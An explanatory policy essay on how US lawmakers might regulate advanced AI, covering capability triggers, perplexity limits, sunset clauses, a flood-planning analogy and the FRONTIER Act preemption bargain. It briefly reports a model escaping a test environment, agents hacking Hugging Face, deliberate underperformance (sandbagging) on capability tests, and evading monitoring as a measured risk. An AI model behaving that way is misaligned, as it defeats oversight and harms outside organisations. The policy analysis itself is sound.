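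Leicht thinks conditional rules look elegant but work very badly in practice, partly because it is hard to measure whether the condition has been met. If the condition is vague, such as the verdict of an expert panel, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If it is specific, such as a score on a test, companies can manipulate it, most worryingly by making a capable model do badly on purpose (sandbagging). He doesn't think other indicators solve the problem. The same chips can serve many purposes, so tracking where companies send computing power gives little warning of a new training method. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to observe but may come too late.

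His other reason is political. Lawmakers want to show voters that they have dealt with a concern, and a law that does nothing for years gives them little to show. Leicht thinks such laws suit subjects that few voters follow, and that AI is no longer one of those subjects.

American unemployment insurance is a useful test of both objections because it has included a conditional rule since 1970. Under the basic trigger, workers in a state can get extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average for the same period in the previous two years. Government agencies collect the numbers, which are hard to fake. But the measure drifted as a smaller share of unemployed people claimed benefits, so the same hardship produced a lower figure. In 1992, Congress gave states the option of a second trigger based on the ordinary unemployment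 rate.

Congress has also repeatedly created separate emergency benefits during recessions, even though automatic ones already existed. This fits Leicht's point about credit, though many members also thought the automatic benefits were too small. The political objection is therefore serious, but it applies mainly to a conditional rule that has to pass on its own. The Illinois audit requirement, which begins only in 2028, passed as part of a bill with other duties that start a year earlier. A conditional clause could pass the same way, because its sponsor would get credit for the parts of the bill that take effect immediately.

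### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a conditional rule for the industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a requirement that companies show their safeguards are good enough before they pass each limit.

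Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. Developers take a text that was not in the training data and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had narrowed the choice to four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

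Gains in training efficiency affect a perplexity threshold less than a compute threshold. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts it is exactly the right measure.

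The proposal lacks most of what a rule needs. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since by its own account OpenAI temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models in September, because an agent had got out of a test environment, even though the pause hurt it competitively. But the pause was voluntary, and the company could choose differently next time. Winter and Bullock observe that a group of companies has no legal power over a member that ignores the group's standards.

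On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and a critique. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version of the plan in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This rule would require measuring both the model and the monitoring, and there is no agreed scale for the monitoring.

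Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

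A company could also change its training, with little effort, so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Leicht had predicted this manipulation 17 months earlier. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways nobody intended. Anthropic says it has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) infers from Anthropic's reply that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

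Even if companies report pretraining loss honestly, a limit based on it might not last long. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would have lasted four and a half years at the old pace, but less than eight months at the new one. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own private code, so a shared limit would need a different text that no company had trained on.

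Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, but the evidence for the first drawback comes from OpenAI's own models and is hard to dispute. Perplexity alone would make a poor trigger. Kaplan proposes also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Several measures are harder to cheat than one, especially if customers pay for what one of them measures. A company that made its finished model look weak would lose sales, although this doesn't deter cheating on models that a company uses only internally. More measures also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of wrongly triggering the rule in a given year, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough to trigger it, the chance of a false alarm is 27%. If the rule requires two, the chance falls to about 3%, but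 a company then has to hold down only two of the three measures to escape the rule.

### Expiry dates and delegated updates

A legislature that can't find a good trigger can pass a rule that applies now and make it easy to change. A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, guarantees another policy window. It also reverses the effect that Freitas-Groff found in state referendums, where fading attention helped keep laws in place. With a sunset clause, the law lapses if attention fades, and its supporters have to win again to keep it.

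In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004. Even a law with wide support can lapse, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did. The act, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks, expired on September 30, 2025, as the government shut down over an unrelated budget dispute. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only temporarily.

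Renewal also takes work. After Colorado passed a general sunset law in 1976, some three dozen states adopted laws that made agencies regularly justify their existence. About a third later repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took so much time. For AI, an expiry date makes most sense on a limit that might prove mistaken, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. It makes little sense for an agency that needs years to hire and train experts, because they may not take a job that could end with the next budget dispute.

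*Delegated updating* lets an agency revise parts of a law without a new vote. Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for it with SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of the time. That figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, but it was far below the cutoff. Changing the cutoff would have taken a new bill.

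Legislators have to choose what to delegate, and they may guess wrong. The EU let the Commission change the compute threshold but wrote into the Act itself that duties apply to models, not companies. It is now often unclear when a company that modifies an existing model has created a new model with its own duties. In the United States, the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress can delegate, and Winter and Bullock concede that agencies answer less directly to voters.

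An agency may also leave its power unused. As of September 2026, the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold. It would help if the law changed the threshold by a formula every year unless the agency decided otherwise. American income tax brackets have risen with inflation this way since 1985, without a vote each time.

### How London plans for a rising sea

London's flood defence plan combines thresholds, reviews and stages. In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed more than 300 people in England. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that can close off the river, began operating 29 years later, in 1982. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning what should follow the barrier.

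Nobody could say how far the sea would rise when planners drew up Thames Estuary 2100, London's flood plan, which the government approved in 2012. They assumed a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also checked that London would still have workable options if the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres.

They kept several options open instead of picking one defence for the whole century. For each option, such as higher walls, an improved barrier or a new one downstream, they worked out how much extra water it could cope with. They then estimated when the water would reach that threshold and subtracted the time needed to plan and build the next defence, which gave the date for a decision. Suppose the present defences can cope with another 40 centimetres and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the defences will last 80 years and the decision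 can wait for 50. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, they will last 40 years and the decision is due in 10.

In the meantime, the agency maintains the existing defences and asks local councils to keep riverside land free for higher walls. Keeping the land free costs much less than building on it and preserves some later options that would otherwise disappear. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier has to close. It reviews them about every five years and revises the whole plan about every ten.

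The 2023 revision moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The government now has until 2040 to choose between improving the barrier and replacing it, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. No flood was needed to prompt the change in schedule, but the walls still need funding.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The same subtraction works for AI. Suppose a government wants trained inspectors in place before AI can complete month-long software tasks (about 160 hours of human work) with 80% reliability. Suppose also that building the inspectorate takes two years. METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every 210 days, it will reach 160 hours in August 2029, and the government has until August 2027 to begin. If it doubles every 135 days, it will reach 160 hours in June 2028, and the government should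 have begun by June 2026.

This calculation is much less reliable than London's. A tide gauge measures sea level directly, but AI capabilities are measured indirectly, and a company could make its model look less capable to avoid adding safeguards. Engineers also know what height of water will spill over a given wall. Nobody knows at what time horizon or perplexity AI becomes hard to control, so even a perfect measurement would not show how close the danger is. London's planners know how to build a barrier, whereas developers still disagree about which safeguards would be enough for the most capable models.

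Speed is another difference. Revising the plan every ten years is frequent for a barrier that takes 30 years to build. An inspectorate that takes two years to set up would need a new plan every eight months to match that proportion. Few legislatures could keep up that pace, but an agency could if the law allowed it.

Some of London's method still applies to AI. Planners can use the time a response takes to work out when someone has to begin it. They can also look for equivalents of the riverside land, steps that require little now and keep a later option available. For AI, these might include a legal right to enter a data centre, or a hiring rule that lets an agency recruit engineers within weeks.

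### What each design needs from a window

| Design | Needed from a window now | Left for later | If the capability comes early | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Money, hiring powers and reporting duties | Every decision about limits | Experts are in place, but no limits are ready | The agency has to keep its budget for years with little to show |
| Conditional rule | Agreement on a duty and a measurable trigger | A judgement that AI has reached the trigger | Duties begin without a new law, if the measure works | The measure may no longer mean what it did |
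| Revisable rule | Agreement on a duty that applies now, and on who can change it | Reviews and renewals | Some duties already apply, but the first review may come too late | Reviews keep the rule current, if somebody carries them out |

Building government capacity needs the least political agreement during a policy window, because lawmakers can vote to hire experts without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but it also leaves the most work for later. A conditional rule needs more agreement now, but it is the only one of the three that can impose a strict new duty at short notice without another vote. A revisable rule needs enough political support to bind companies from the start, which may exist only after an accident. Lawmakers are also most likely to write a rule they later regret in that period, so an expiry date is most useful then.

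The designs also depend on one another. A conditional rule and a useful review both need someone other than the companies to take the measurements. A team that can get only one small clause into a bill in 2027 could ask for an agency with the right to run a fixed set of research tasks on each company's best models, including those used only internally. The results would immediately help anyone trying to judge how close automated research is. If a larger policy window opened later, the agency would have a record of the measure, including how far companies had distorted it, and Congress could decide whether to use it as a trigger for a conditional rule.

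## What does the American window of 2026 and 2027 call for?

Any clause on advanced AI that Congress adopts in 2027 will probably be part of a bargain over *preemption*, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Much of the AI industry wants one national rule, while many safety and consumer groups want to keep the state laws. Neither side has had the votes to win outright.

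### How the bargain took shape

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without giving anything in return. A 2025 budget package would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and a later compromise would have shortened this to five. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and the free-market legal group WLF (2026) concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise.

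Mythos made a compromise on preemption possible. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the model's hacking abilities had persuaded her to join him, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered the first serious federal rules for advanced AI in exchange for three years of preemption.

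Mythos fits the narrow definition of a focusing event because it suddenly revealed that serious harm was possible, although it hurt nobody. The executive branch reacted quickly and erratically. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, proposed that companies prove their models safe before release, as drug makers do. The June 12 ban relied on export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and formally covered only foreigners' use of Fable 5, an Anthropic model in the same class as Mythos. Congress produced only a draft, and Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy California's SB 53 almost word for word.

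In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that other House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the September recess until AI safeguards passed. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

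Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, although AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page last recorded its status. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The defence bill is more likely than the FRONTIER Act to carry AI policy this month. As of December 3, Congress was considering whether to use it to tighten export controls on AI chips, The Washington Sun reported.

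### A forecast of three phases

Anton Leicht predicted much of this at the start of the year in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). He expected deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could get any law then on offer in the next Congress instead, on better terms and with more of the credit. A short policy window would then open early in 2027, when few lawmakers would be content to have done nothing about AI. It would close around late 2027, as candidates for the 2028 presidential nominations began to campaign. Primaries reward candidates who stand out from their party, and a bipartisan law would take away an issue they could use.

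The deadlock happened as he predicted, and it continued through two shocks he had not foreseen. He was less accurate about the form of the bargain. He thought supporters of preemption would attach it to a child safety bill, which Democrats would find hard to oppose, but Obernolte and Trahan attached it to rules on catastrophic risk. He also expected little policy of any kind in 2026, but the White House banned a model and Illinois passed an audit law.

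It is too early to check the second phase, and there are reasons to doubt it. A bill will still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto it. Leicht thought Trump would sign a cross-party compromise because rejecting one would hurt Vice President Vance's chances in 2028, but a bill written by Democratic committees would be easier to reject. During the earlier fight over the defence bill, LawAI judged that the most likely result of negotiations over preemption was no deal.

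Even if the window opens, it will be short. January 3 to the end of October is ten months, or about seven without the August recess and the weeks committees spend organising themselves. Committees usually write their versions of the defence bill in spring and early summer, so a team that wants a clause in the next bill should have it ready by about April.

### Who wants what, and why

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted a law sooner. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, even imperfect ones, and to strengthen them later. He wanted states to keep legislating in the meantime and endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors.

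OpenAI's support for these rules is meaningful because it would have to obey them, but it would also benefit from them. A national standard would spare it a growing set of state laws, and Lehane wrote two months after OpenAI's own agents had caused the incident that alarmed Congress. His advice to fix the law later assumes that Congress will return to it, but Congress did not return to the Toxic Substances Control Act for forty years. A weak AI law would do more damage during such a delay if it also displaced state laws.

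Democrats who preferred to wait now have a stronger position, as Leicht predicted. They will choose which bills get hearings and write the first drafts. But they still need Republican votes and the president's signature, so some preemption will probably remain in any deal. Waiting will have delayed a law by perhaps six months if one passes in the first half of 2027, and by far longer if the window never opens. Democrats also had a partisan reason to wait, since they would get more of the credit.

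Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a stronger law than either bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. After the June ban, Anthropic has an obvious interest in replacing improvised orders with a legal procedure. It could also afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

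According to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks is a venture capitalist who advises the president and was behind the 2025 executive order, so he has a record to defend and investments that new rules could affect. His charge is somewhat persuasive where the plan relies on judgement, because officials who decide whether a training run is too risky will depend on the leading companies for advice and might be stricter with their rivals. It is less persuasive against the wait, which would bind the companies with the strongest models first and give others time to catch up.

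A wait of 60 to 90 days is also modest. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 135 days, it would grow by 36% to 59% during the wait. Testers could use the delay only if the government had already hired them, and it would be too short for Congress to pass a law.

Some opponents of preemption want the states to lead. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, prefers a law modeled on the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states go further. Both groups have campaigned against preemption and would find it hard to praise a deal that included any. A national minimum would protect the public better than either bill, but it would not give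 companies the relief from future state laws that they are bargaining for.

Others want no new rules, or as few as possible. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, has dismissed most warnings about the technology as speculation. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht reported that Leading the Future, a political fund whose early backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, planned to spend $10 million in three weeks on an earlier push for preemption. Leicht found some of the fund's arguments reasonable but noted that it had proposed no text for the federal framework it said it wanted. The case for restraint is that a mistaken law tends to last. That case became harder to make after Mythos, when even Sacks conceded that the hacking risks were "more on the real side," as Leicht and Phillips-Robins recalled.

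### What states would give up, and for what

The two House texts offer different trades. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, before the November update.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Licensed auditors examine each large developer every six months | A yearly compliance audit for large developers, and continuing assessment by a licensed organisation for the very largest |
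| If the review goes badly | Unclear | If the danger is imminent, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development or use |
| Incidents to report | Can include incidents that harm nobody | Include loss of control, with no stated requirement of injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | No provision |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
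| Length of preemption | Three years | No limit in the summary |

Under either House text, a federal agency would license auditors and could set minimum standards for safety plans, which states can't easily do. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency clear power to say who may conduct them, and the companies choose and pay the auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. California has no power to set minimum standards for safety plans, so xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms.

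Bullock still judged that the June draft would do more harm than good as written. Courts might read "specifically regulating" to cover any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model. That could include parts of a Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state rules on children's chatbots. He was more worried that states would lose the chance to pass new laws in response to whatever AI could do in 2028 or 2029.

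On current trends, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 37-fold in three years if it doubles every 210 days, and nearly 280-fold if it doubles every 135 days. The states have moved faster than Congress, which has passed no law on advanced AI.

All three state laws on advanced AI already let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, so companies don't need preemption to avoid complying twice. Preemption would mainly protect them from new state laws, and what it is worth depends on what states would otherwise have done.

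A rough calculation shows how much protection the federal duties would have to provide to match the state laws over three years. Suppose today's state laws provide protection worth 1 a year, and new state laws would add 0.5 in the second year and another 0.5 in the third. The states alone would then provide 1 + 1.5 + 2, or 4.5. If preemption begins as soon as Congress passes the law but the federal duties begin a year later, as audits could under the June draft, those duties must provide 2.25 a year over the remaining two years to match that total. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. These scores are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

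| Design of the deal | New state laws would have added nothing | Added 0.5 a year | Added 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad preemption from the day the law passes | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Broad preemption once federal duties begin | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| The same, but narrow enough to leave states half of their new laws | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.75 |

Delaying preemption until the federal duties apply lowers the required value by half a point in every column. The delay should also be easy to defend, since a company has little reason to object to obeying a state law until its federal replacement takes effect. Narrowing the preemption helps only if states would have kept passing laws, which seems likely.

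The length of preemption also matters. Over six years instead of three, the figure of 1.38 rises to 1.75, because the states would have added more by then. A permanent but narrow clause could therefore be worse than a temporary one, unless the federal rules also improve with time. However, the federal duties would continue after a three-year preemption ended. This favours the deal, but the table leaves it out.

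The largest uncertainty is whether the Commerce Department would carry out the law. Howard Lutnick, its secretary, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If there is an even chance that the department takes its duties seriously, and the duties achieve nothing if it doesn't, every figure in the table doubles. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against neglect by the department by letting state attorneys general enforce it too.

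Some federal duties could plausibly be worth twice the current state laws. Auditors would have to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own plan. They would need access to models that the company uses only internally. Someone would need the power to act on the auditors' findings, and an agency would need the power to update the definitions as AI changes. A law that only copied the states' disclosure rules would not be worth three years of preemption.

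The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. Its assessors would have continuing access to unredacted records and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The secretary could then suspend a model provisionally for 45 days or, after a full finding, for 90 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would prevent a repeat of the June ban. But the secretary could not use this power against a serious danger that is not yet imminent.

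According to the summary, the Commerce Department could also raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That would suit a law meant to cover only the few largest developers rather than every dangerous model.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the narrower FRONTIER Act after seven weeks of revisions, according to Capitol Releases. In ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Carson welcomed some changes but still objected to the preemption clause, and ARI criticised the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

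### Work for a drafter, a funder and a research group

A drafter may be most useful in the weeks before Trahan releases her new text. Her office had signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower and audit provisions, and Bullock names a bill by Senator Grassley as the best source for the whistleblower provisions. The drafter could also send wording that starts preemption only when the federal duties apply, ends it on a set date and lets the agency lower thresholds as well as raise them. Another clause could come from OpenAI's Lehane, who said companies should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. That clause would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which the state laws may not cover.

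From January the same drafter should also have versions that fit into other people's bills. Leicht warns that negotiators will trade away a separate section on advanced AI first, so he would make it part of something voters already care about. In a child safety bill, for example, he would replace age checks with tests of whether a model deceives or flatters its users. An agency that learned to run such tests on chatbots could later use them on more capable models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have instead separated the safety rules from the sections on jobs and schools, and it should become clear in 2027 which approach was right.

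Ten months is too short for a funder to create a new organisation that affects the bill, but long enough to fund another drafter on an existing team, or a specialist on loan to a group that lacks one. American private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, but they can pay for research and general running costs. Matching the industry's advertising would be expensive and probably futile.

The funder should also keep money for the period after a law passes. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on safety plans, auditor licensing and which model changes trigger new duties. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those rules would be due in January 2028. By then primaries may have closed the window in Congress, but the agency would still be taking comments, and companies will send lawyers to that process. The bill would also create demand for independent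 assessors. Few exist, and training them could begin now.

A research group could answer questions that the negotiators are guessing at. It could identify which existing state laws a court would probably strike down under each version of the preemption clause. Bullock notes that there is no agreement on this, and that many opponents would drop their objections to the June draft if it clearly displaced only the three laws on advanced AI. The group could also work out how an assessor would apply the FRONTIER Act's main standard, which requires precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to make that comparison, and companies will propose their own methods if there is no alternative.

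Both studies would have to be short and ready by spring. In April 2027, committee staff could use ten pages on preemption. By November, the most likely readers would be the presidential campaigns.
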